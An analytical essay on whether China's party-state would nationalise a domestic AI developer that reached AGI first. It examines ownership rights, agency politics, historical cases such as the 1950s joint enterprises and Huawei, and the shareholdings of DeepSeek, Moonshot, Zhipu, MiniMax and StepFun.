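# Would China nationalise advanced AI? State ownership, party control and elite power in authoritarian systems

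## China's AI developers and the party-state above them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and most of the leading Chinese developers are private firms in a one-party state. The question is whether China would nationalise advanced AI if one of these firms built AGI before any American rival did.

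The Chinese state might take over the company by buying or seizing a majority of its shares. It might instead leave the owners their shares but dictate the company's main decisions. Or effective control might pass to a small group of leaders, officials and connected families who act in the state's name. These outcomes can overlap, because a company that the state owns on paper may still answer to a handful of people. The premise is hypothetical, since in December 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months.

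Controlling AI largely means controlling a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The file is easy to move because even three trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, fit on a single large hard drive. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguishes such models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Without these, outsiders can run and adapt a model but cannot recreate it. Several of the best Chinese developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copied them. A government that wanted exclusive control of a model would therefore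 have to step in before release.

### The developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and puts research ahead of products. Its R1 model of January 2025 persuaded many people abroad that Chinese developers could work at the frontier. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, the strongest open-weight series at the end of 2026. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University and sells its GLM models largely to businesses and public bodies. MiniMax built its business on consumer apps, with many users outside China, and works on video and voice as well as text. StepFun, a Shanghai startup, specialises in models that handle text, sound and images together, and is targeting the phone and car markets.

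The large platforms can fund AI from their other businesses. Alibaba runs online shopping and a cloud service, and its Qwen models are popular with developers who build on open weights. Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese adults use, so it can offer a model to a billion existing users. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, has one of the country's most popular chatbots, Doubao. Baidu, the search company, released the first major Chinese software framework for building AI models in 2016. Huawei makes telecoms equipment but is relevant here mostly for its Ascend chips, the main domestic alternative to those of the American designer Nvidia.

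State laboratories work alongside these firms. In 2020 the Beijing municipal government and the science ministry backed the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), under the computer-vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a separate body, and Shanghai also has a large laboratory. Such institutions train much of the country's AI talent, and some startups began inside them, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China. But they do not make the leading models, so the state would still have much to nationalise.

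MERICS found that chipmaking received the heaviest state support. A national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in a third that the government announced in 2024. Model developers received less direct help, mostly vouchers from local governments that covered 20 to 50 percent of the cost of computing. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) treats an official slogan as the key to the whole policy: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The government's part includes power stations, data centres in the western provinces, procurement rules that favour domestic chips, and university places. The enterprises are still mostly privately owned, though state funds have bought into several of the startups.

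### How far behind the Americans

The most recent measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

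Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure China's lag only because the strongest open models are Chinese. (Amazon's best open-weight model was 177 days behind by Raschka's count.) MERICS noted in 2025 that many Chinese companies publish slightly older models and keep their most advanced ones closed, which would make the true gap smaller. But American laboratories may have reached a given score privately well before they released anything, which would make it larger.

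The lag is also longer on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from mid-2026, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a gap of around 3 percent, but this measures performance, not time. On Raschka's index, a score about 8 percent below the leader's put Kimi three months behind.

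Chips account for much of the gap. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese firms can design substitutes, but according to MERICS, SMIC was the only Chinese manufacturer that could make them at the necessary precision in 2025, and Huawei had a claim on up to 70 percent of its capacity. Fast memory was a second bottleneck. DeepSeek considered Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training, the long computation that produces a model's weights.

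Chinese developers got around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The Information reported that these chips were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires an export licence for chips bound for a foreign data centre that offers Chinese firms more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu has already missed its November date for GLM-5.5.

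American companies have meanwhile moved against distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique suits developers short of computing power, because an answer that took a lot of computing to produce can be reused many times as training data. Sources disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people who knew the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. In October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that their lag of three to six months could reach nine months if they lost access to distillation altogether, according to The News International's *US chip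 curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

A developer that learns from a stronger model's answers can come close to that model but needs something of its own to surpass it, which affects how likely China is to take the lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates home-grown capability (domestic chips, talent and data) from capability that Chinese firms derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. It examines what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down and China did not. Such a slowdown could let China take the lead, as could a domestic breakthrough in chips or training methods, and neither looks impossible.

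### The Party and the government

The Chinese Communist Party sets policy, and the government carries it out. Party committees sit inside ministries, courts, universities and many companies, and the most senior officials are Party members whose careers depend on the Party's personnel department. The two can therefore be treated as one system of rule, the party-state. The seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping, is at the top and settles the largest questions. The full Politburo has about two dozen members and meets roughly once a month. The State Council, headed by the premier, is the cabinet.

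Below them, four agencies would have a hand in the fate of an AI company.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. It doubles as the office of a Party commission, and companies must register generative AI services with it before they offer them to the public.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning agency. It drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments, data centres among them.
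- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles foreign trade and investment. Its export controls cover technology as well as goods, so it can stop an algorithm from leaving the country.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds the central government's shares in roughly a hundred large enterprises, such as China Mobile. None of the developers described above is among them.

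These bodies compete. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes in its history of Chinese AI policy how leadership passed from one to another. The science ministry coordinated the 2017 national AI plan. The CAC took the lead between 2020 and 2022, when the Party was reining in the technology companies. The NDRC gained ground after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how far behind Chinese developers were. The order in which agencies sign a regulation is one sign of their rank, and the NDRC signed the July 2023 generative AI rules second of seven agencies, after the CAC.

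The CAC's April 2023 draft of those rules required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied privately, and the final text was milder. Carnegie sees a wider pattern in which leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. If the pattern holds, a Chinese firm that reached AGI first would do so when leaders were unusually confident, and could expect tighter control. But the pattern rests on only a few policy shifts since 2017, and Carnegie itself finds the present phase hard to read, because technological confidence has risen while the economy has weakened.

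### Is Beijing aiming at AGI?

Specialists disagree about whether China's leaders want AGI specifically or just a lot of useful AI. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that China is not racing towards AGI. They reported that most of the influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought present methods were promising but probably insufficient. They also wrote that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. In their account, the leadership wanted growth and saw spreading AI through the economy as a way to end dependence on cheap exports.

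The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 fits that account. Its headline targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed a penetration rate of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are adoption targets, which China could meet with models well short of AGI.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, interprets the same plan as a recent step in a pursuit of AGI that began with the national AI plan of 2017 and continued through a Politburo study session in 2018 and local programmes from 2020 onwards. He concludes that deployment and frontier research are parts of one strategy, in which deployment brings revenue and political legitimacy and frontier research secures a capability that no foreign government can cut off.

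Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of one Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, 通用, mean "general" in the sense of "for general use", like a part that fits many machines. The full term is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", which is any system that handles many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, and either sense would have been natural at the time.

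Johnson's earliest evidence is ambiguous. He cites a phrase in the 2017 plan that he translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The characters for AGI appear there in sequence, but "general" may well modify "models and theory" instead. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term for AGI, which is hard to reconcile with reading the phrase as a reference to AGI. He counts a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry as another sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. Officials there contrasted "general" large models with industry-specific ones, so "general" may mean only "not made for one industry".

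Other items on his list are firmer. BIGAI's stated purpose is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In measures issued in 2023, Beijing's municipal government called for new paths to 通用人工智能 through robotics and brain-inspired systems, which suggests it wanted more than better chatbots. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, avoided the ambiguity of the Chinese term by using the Latin letters "AGI". He called AGI a certainty and a step towards superintelligence, but his ambitions are weak evidence of the Politburo's.

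The texts support a somewhat narrower claim than Johnson's. By 2023 some state-backed researchers and city governments were pursuing AGI in the strong sense, and the central leadership wanted both frontier models and wide adoption. The texts do not establish that the leadership had adopted AGI as a national goal by 2025. The absence of such a goal would not protect a company that succeeded, because success can itself attract the leadership's interest, as it did with DeepSeek. According to Carnegie, DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 seems to have surprised China's leaders, who then invited leading AI figures to high-level Party meetings and pressed local governments to speed up deployment.

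## What nationalising an AI company would mean

A government usually nationalises a company by taking its shares. With a steelworks, this largely determines who controls it. But an AI developer's weights are easy to copy, and the computers that run them may belong to another company, so owning the shares gives the government less control over the technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats outright seizure as the most extreme of many possible controls, and argues that the word "nationalisation" can obscure the more precise issues of custody, release and final decision rights.

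At least five rights are at stake in an AI company:

- Cash-flow rights are the claim to a share of the company's profits and value.
- Voting rights let shareholders elect directors and approve the largest decisions, such as a merger.
- Residual control rights are the power to decide whatever law and contracts leave open.
- Custody is physical possession of the weights and of the computing power that runs them.
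- Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom the company offers a model.

The founder of a small startup may hold all five, but as a company grows they come to be held by different people. Founders often sell the right to most of the profits and keep most of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 51.3 percent of the votes in Google's parent company with 14 percent of its equity, according to Hawes's *Why is Huawei So Strange?* A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company splits custody with that company. A developer that publishes its weights gives up exclusive custody.

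Formal nationalisation is the transfer of a company's majority ownership to the state, by purchase or seizure. It gives the state most of the cash-flow and voting rights. Residual control rights, custody of the model weights and release authority normally follow, though not automatically. Functional nationalisation is state command of a company's main decisions while its legal ownership stays private. It transfers the residual control rights to the state. Custody and release authority would usually have to move as well, because a state that could neither access the weights nor stop a release would have little control over the company.

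The power to approve or block an AI company's releases does not by itself amount to nationalisation. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market without nationalising the manufacturer, which still chooses what to research and whom to hire. In an AI company, the comparable choices include what to train next, which projects get scarce computing power and who leads the laboratory. Functional nationalisation begins when officials routinely make those choices, though the boundary is a matter of degree. The Cairo Review predicts that American controls will tighten in stages, from compulsory reporting, through permission for certain training runs and releases, to classified development and government-directed use of computing capacity. Reporting and permission requirements are regulation, however strict, but government direction of development and computing would be close to functional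 nationalisation even if the company remained entirely privately owned.

### Ownership as control over what contracts leave open

The idea of residual control comes from the economics of the firm. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) asked what a company gains by buying its supplier instead of signing a contract with it. Their answer starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. The rights over an asset that the contract lists are called specific rights. The rest are residual rights, and owning the asset means holding them.

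Their simplest example is a publisher that hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants more copies. The contract does not cover a second print run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether there will be one.

The formal model has two managers and two dates. At the first date, the managers sign a contract that specifies only who owns each asset, because later decisions are too complex to describe in advance. Each manager *i* then makes an investment *a<sub>i</sub>*, such as effort, that no court could verify. At the second date, the owner of each asset chooses how to use it, *q<sub>i</sub>*, and each manager receives a benefit *B<sub>i</sub>*[*a<sub>i</sub>*, *φ<sub>i</sub>*(*q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>)], where *φ<sub>i</sub>* represents how the use of both assets affects that manager. By then the choices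 are clear enough to bargain over, so the managers agree on the most productive use of the assets whoever owns them. Ownership affects how they divide the gains, because it determines what each can do if the talks fail. The division they expect affects how much each invests.

Suppose a second print run would bring in $100,000 more than the printing costs, but only if the publisher has already spent $60,000 on promotion. If the printer owns the press, it can refuse the job, so the two might split the $100,000 evenly. The publisher's $50,000 would not cover the promotion, so a publisher that foresaw the split would not promote the book. If the publisher owned the press, it would keep the whole $100,000, and the promotion would pay. But the printer would have less reason to find better ways of running a press it didn't own.

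The same reasoning implies that nationalisation would discourage effort. Founders and researchers put in effort that no contract can specify, and they have less reason to do so if they expect the state to take the decisions, and the gains, once a model succeeds. A promise of restraint does not solve this. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot commit to intervene only when intervention helps, because residual rights are by definition the ones nobody could write down beforehand. A government that promised to leave a laboratory alone except in an emergency would itself decide what counted as an emergency.

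AI contracts leave much unsettled because neither side knows what the next model will be able to do. In early 2026 the American developer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon over military use. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Cairo Review, they disagreed over who should draw the line between safe use and strategically necessary use. Anthropic had tried to settle those two uses in advance, as specific rights, but the military objected to a supplier having any veto.

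The theory assumes that a government generally respects the owner's rights. Grossman and Hart define those rights as all those that the owner has not given away and that "the government or some other party has not taken by force". This exception is a passing qualification in their discussion of a market economy, but in a one-party state it could cover most of the important rights over a private company.

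### How much ownership matters in China

Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over the companies it owns, and more over the companies it does not own, than its shareholdings suggest.

Their evidence on state enterprises consists largely of cases in which the enterprises disobeyed the state. In March 2010 SASAC, the state's shareholding agency, ordered 78 enterprises to leave the property business while Beijing was trying to hold down house prices. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had complied, and many had expanded their property holdings. SASAC also planned to merge about two dozen smaller enterprises into one holding company, but a year after its founding the company had acquired only one of them. When the state did get its way, it often acted as a regulator. For example, the state-owned liquor makers Maotai and Wuliangye were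 setting minimum resale prices for their distributors. The planning agency, the NDRC, summoned their executives and warned them that they were breaking competition law, as it could have done with private firms, and nobody used the state's votes to instruct the boards.

Private companies had little protection from the same officials. In 2010 the NDRC called in the main producers of cooking oil and ordered them to freeze prices for four months. They complied, although the NDRC had no formal power to set those prices. In 2009 the state-owned Shandong Steel struck a deal for 67 percent of Rizhao Steel, a private rival, under the provincial government's restructuring plan. Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, had objected repeatedly and moved 30 percent of Rizhao's assets into a company listed in Hong Kong to resist the takeover.

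Milhaupt and Zheng attribute both halves of the pattern to what they call capture. Large companies of every kind prosper by staying close to the party-state and serving its goals, which earns them cheap credit, subsidies and protection from competitors. Ninety-five of the hundred largest private companies, and eight of the ten largest internet companies, had a founder or controller who was or had been a member of a body such as a people's congress. Those seats carry little formal power, so the figures are better evidence that companies have access to officials than that they obey them, and companies can influence officials as well as be influenced by them.

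Milhaupt and Zheng describe their evidence on state enterprises as circumstantial and say that ownership still matters. Their cases also predate most of Xi Jinping's tightening of Party control. A four-month price freeze is a much simpler order than an instruction on how to train a frontier model. Officials could check a price in any shop, but they would need expert help to know whether a laboratory was really following a research order. The cases show that private ownership is a weak defence against a determined Chinese official, but not that officials already run the private companies. An unused power to intervene falls short of functional nationalisation, since otherwise every company in China would count as nationalised and the term would be useless.

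The state keeps buying shares in private companies, which is a problem for this argument. If officials can freeze a company's prices by summoning its managers, the state should have little need to buy shares in it. Global Finance's *Parsing State Ownership In China* found that nearly a quarter of China's listed private companies had minority owners who answer, at least indirectly, to the State Council. The Wire China reported that a national AI investment fund was finalising talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The Rizhao deal also counts against the argument, because officials who could direct Du's steelworks at will would have had less reason to make him sell it.

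Some of this buying has little to do with control. Global Finance's count includes shares held by China Securities Finance, a state-backed body that bought across the market to halt the crash of 2015. Startups also need capital, and a state fund may invest to help them grow. But unlike orders, shares carry a claim on profits, which could be enormous if a company built AGI. A stake that comes with a board seat, as some very small "golden shares" do, also lets an official see plans before the company carries them out, whereas an order is useful only if officials already know what to ask for. Shares can also keep out a foreign buyer without a ban.

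The objection therefore narrows the claim in *Beyond Ownership* but does not overturn it. Shares give the state routine influence and part of the proceeds. But in an open conflict over a critical decision, majority private ownership would still give the company little protection from the state.

### Four hard cases

The People's Republic has taken over nearly all of its private industry once before, and it left many of the owners with a nominal claim. Regulations of September 1954 provided for joint state-private enterprises, at first one factory at a time. The state invested in a business, sent in officials and led its management, without needing a majority of the capital. The owners kept their shares and received up to roughly a quarter of the profits.

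In early 1956 the government began to convert whole trades at once, and by the end of the year very little private industry remained. Former owners received fixed interest, generally 5 percent a year on an official valuation of their property, regardless of how much the enterprise earned. Many stayed on as salaried managers. The payments stopped in 1966.

The joint enterprises of 1956 are hard to classify because their owners were paid fixed interest. The owners still had a property claim, as they would under functional nationalisation, but it had become more like a bond than a share, with no vote and no part in any growth. The enterprises are best understood as a transition from functional to formal nationalisation, which was complete when the payments ended. State control of supplies had made this transition easier. By 1955 most private factories depended on the state for orders and materials,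 so their owners already had few decisions to make. The state could gain similar control over AI developers by controlling their access to computing power.

Huawei is the standard example of how hard it can be to tell who owns a Chinese company. It describes itself as employee-owned and has shown journalists a ten-volume register of its employee shareholders. *Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke, 2019) traced the legal structure through corporate records. A holding company owns all of the operating business. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1.14 percent of the holding company, and a body called a trade union committee owns the other 98.86 percent. Employees hold "virtual shares", which give them a contractual claim to part of the profits. They cannot transfer these shares, and they give them up for a redemption payment when they leave the company.

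Trade unions in China belong to a national federation under Party control. Their officials answer to the levels above them, and if a union is dissolved, its assets go to the next level up. Balding and Clarke concluded that Huawei is effectively state-owned if the committee is a genuine union body and works as Chinese unions normally do. In much of the later argument over the paper, people ignored these conditions.

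Hawes rejects the condition. Shenzhen's 1997 rules required companies with employee shareholding schemes to register the shares in the union's name, but gave the union no decision-making power. On this reading, the committee holds the shares in name only, an arrangement that also lets Huawei avoid a legal limit of fifty shareholders for a company of its type. Employees elect a 115-member commission, with one vote per virtual share, and the commission chooses the board. Senior managers dominate the commission because they hold more of these shares and 32 of the seats appear to be reserved, and Ren has a veto over important decisions. Hawes finds no evidence that the state controls Huawei through its shares or picks its managers.

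Hawes's account fits the history better because it explains why a union committee appears on the register. But it relies heavily on Huawei's disclosures about its own rules, and Balding and Clarke are right that outsiders know almost nothing about how the committee works. In both accounts, ordinary employees do not run the company and Ren can block the board's decisions. Neither finding rules out state pressure by other routes, which the cooking-oil producers faced.

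The United States offers clearer examples of the five rights being held separately. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants. Under the terms Intel announced, the government received no board seat and no special access to information, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received an option to buy a further 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

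The US government has had more influence over a company when it owned fewer shares. In March 2009, as Milhaupt and Zheng recount, the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors by threatening to withhold rescue money. The government did not acquire its 60 percent stake until June.

In the case closest to AGI, the US government restricted a company's models without taking shares in it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5, which it had offered only to selected organisations. Officials had heard that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and reach its full hacking abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner anywhere access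 to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. The same day, at the government's request, another developer limited its new models to partners whose names it had shared with officials. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Miller (2026) reported the end of the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

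The order's legal basis was thin. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complied without waiting for a court to rule on whether the order was valid, so a letter that may have exceeded the department's powers kept both models offline for two weeks.

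The table applies the five rights to all four cases. For the companies that do not mainly sell AI models, custody means possession of the key productive assets, and release authority means the power to decide what the company sells and to whom.

| Case | Cash-flow rights | Voting rights | Residual control | Custody | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint state-private enterprises, 1954–55 | Shared between the state and private owners | Shared, with the state's side leading | Mostly the state | The enterprise, under state managers | Mostly the state, through orders and supplies |
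| Joint state-private enterprises, from 1956 | The state, after fixed interest to former owners | The state | The state | The state | The state |
| Huawei, 2019 | Employees by contract, and Ren | Union committee on paper, with employee representatives choosing the board | Senior managers and Ren | Huawei | Huawei, within regulations |
| Intel, after August 2025 | About 90 percent private, 10 percent US government | The same, but the government mostly votes with the board | Intel's board and managers | Intel | Intel, within export rules |
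| Anthropic's two models, 12–30 June 2026 | Private investors and staff | Private holders | Anthropic's board and managers | Anthropic and its cloud providers | US government for foreign users, and at first for everyone in practice |

Only the joint enterprises qualify as nationalised. In the Anthropic row, the US government holds only release authority, so a state can block a model's release without owning any of its developer. In the Intel row, it owns a tenth of the company but has agreed to leave nearly all decisions to others. A larger stake need not give a state more control. State entities owned 51 percent of the holding company that was the largest shareholder in ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. But Milhaupt and Zheng found that private minority shareholders managed the business under a contract that guaranteed the state a minimum return.

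The rows list rights, but a government may also have influence that doesn't come from any of them. Two weeks before the Intel deal, President Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign. The chief executive stayed, but the government was already pressing Intel before it had a 10 percent stake, and it also sets export rules and hands out subsidies. Any later influence over the company is therefore hard to attribute to the stake.

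### Control and benefit

One group can control a company while another profits from it. Huawei's employees have received much of its profit while a small group of managers ran it. China's former factory owners drew interest for a decade from businesses they had no say in running.

State ownership does not guarantee that the public gains. Between 1994 and 2007 the Chinese government collected no dividends from its enterprises. Central enterprises paid dividends in 2012, but Milhaupt and Zheng report that more than 92 percent of the money went back to them as subsidies. Their managers' formal pay was limited, but they could supplement it with expense accounts, perks and side payments. One study of 1,320 listed Chinese companies estimated the average value of such extras at two to fifty times formal executive pay. The sample was not confined to state enterprises and the range is very wide, so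 the study is only a rough guide to what state managers took. A nationalised AI company could enrich the treasury, its own managers, or officials and their relatives, and transferring its shares to the state would not determine which.

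## Who owns the leading Chinese AI companies

Founders control most of China's leading AI startups, and the state owns minority stakes in them. The fullest account is *Built and Owned* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese corporate ownership. The report follows the shareholders of five developers through corporate records as of 6 August 2026.

| Company | Founders' position | Government bodies' stake | Status |
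|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | 0.28% | Private |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1% | Private |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares; 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| StepFun | 99%, from an outdated register | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; size unknown | Private |

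DeepSeek has since sold more shares, which cut Liang's stake to about 67 percent. Tencent has invested in all five companies and Alibaba in three, although both make competing models.

The figures for the two listed companies are the most reliable, because Hong Kong requires disclosure. Zhipu's figures come from its listing prospectus. Its eight allied shareholders together hold just over the 30 percent of votes that Hong Kong's takeover rules treat as control. At MiniMax, Yan's shares carry extra votes. If they carry ten votes each, the most Hong Kong allows, his 22.7 percent of the shares would give him about 75 percent of the votes, so he is unlikely to have lost control through the company's share sale in July 2026. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent.

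WireScreen calculated most of the other percentages itself, and they need more care.

### Look-through ownership

A look-through stake is a final owner's share of a company, calculated by tracing ownership through funds and partnerships. If a government owns 40 percent of a fund that owns 10 percent of a company, the government's look-through stake is 4 percent of the company's value (0.40 × 0.10). If the government also holds shares in the company through a second fund, the two stakes are added together.

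Votes do not divide in the same way. Chinese investment funds are often limited partnerships, in which limited partners supply most of the money and a general partner manages it. The general partner votes the fund's whole 10 percent stake, even if it put in almost none of the money, and a government that is only a limited partner may have no say.

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, and none is a government body. WireScreen found that eighteen government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1 percent through those shareholders. The national pension reserve holds 7.4 percent, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 percent, the central government's shareholding agency SASAC 1.3 percent and the city government of Yangzhou 1 percent. The smallest stake, 0.1 percent, belongs to a district office. WireScreen lists state enterprises (4.5 percent), government guidance funds (3.6 percent)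 and state-linked insurers (1.8 percent) separately and doesn't include them in the 18.1 percent.

Moonshot's share register shows signs of state ownership, so WireScreen overstates the case when it suggests that a reader of the register would take the company for entirely private. One of the funds that joined the register in July has "social security fund" in its name, and the Chinese technology site 鞭牛士 reported the change under the title *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* ("Several state funds and others buy into Moonshot", 2026). The filing that added the funds also raised Moonshot's registered capital from 1 million to about 1.524 million yuan, so new shares made up about a third of the enlarged company. Much of the state's stake was therefore probably only weeks old when WireScreen measured it.

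The 18.1 percent stake in Moonshot is split among bodies that answer to different governments, and most of these bodies can vote only through fund managers. They therefore have less influence than a single owner of the stake would. Yang has a majority on the company register without their shares.

### Parent companies abroad

WireScreen's figure for Moonshot covers only the group's Beijing operating company. Founders of Chinese startups have usually set up a parent company in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it and the Chinese business at the bottom. Foreign venture funds buy shares in the parent, which can later list outside mainland China. Chinese rules limit foreign ownership of internet businesses, so the parent often controls the Chinese business through contracts that also pass the profits to the parent. The Chinese business's registered shareholders then hold their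 shares largely on the parent's behalf.

In a group of this kind, a shareholder's percentage of the Chinese company may reveal little about who gets the profits. In the plainest example, WireScreen's latest register for StepFun lists the founder as holding 99 percent, although Tencent and several venture firms had financed the company. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is also unclear. Reports have put it between the mid-teens and 36 percent, Moonshot has never confirmed a figure, and shares in a Cayman parent would not appear in Chinese filings.

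The same problem probably explains why WireScreen traced 1.7 percent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 percent to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders, and treated these as personal stakes. Tencent supplied a third of the money in a partnership that owned 8.52 percent of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A third of 8.52 percent is about 2.8 percent, close to the founders' combined 2.7 percent. Tencent more likely invested through a Chinese company whose shares its founders hold on its behalf.

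Some developers are now removing their foreign parent companies. StepFun did so in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering it before a Hong Kong listing. Zhipu listed as a Chinese company, which leaves MiniMax as the only one of the five committed to a foreign parent. WireScreen attributes the change to pressure from Chinese regulators. The change also suits domestic state investors, whose shares are in the Chinese company.

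A Cayman parent company was never much of an obstacle to a state that wanted control of a model, because the staff, the licences and usually the weights were in China. Removing the parent has more effect on who profits and where investors can sue. Investors who move onto the Chinese register hold shares under Chinese law, and a dispute over a forced sale would go to a Chinese court.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

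DeepSeek relied on money from Liang's hedge fund until 2026, when it sought outside investors. It raised 51 billion yuan in June. Liang led the round with about 20 billion, while Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports earlier speculation that the Big Fund, the state's chip investment fund, would lead the round.

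The state's direct stake in DeepSeek was only 0.28 percent, according to the company's register. This matches the terms reported by the business outlet Caixin in *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), which says the National AI Industry Investment Fund paid about 980 million yuan at a valuation of 350 billion. (Jiang's source gave a valuation of 400 billion, at which the same payment would have bought only about 0.25 percent.) The Big Fund did invest indirectly, because its third phase supplied nearly all of the AI fund's money.

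The AI fund got better terms than the other outside investors. 陈 (2026) summarised The Information's reporting on the deal in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up their voting rights and accept a five-year ban on selling. The fund bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and could sell at any time.

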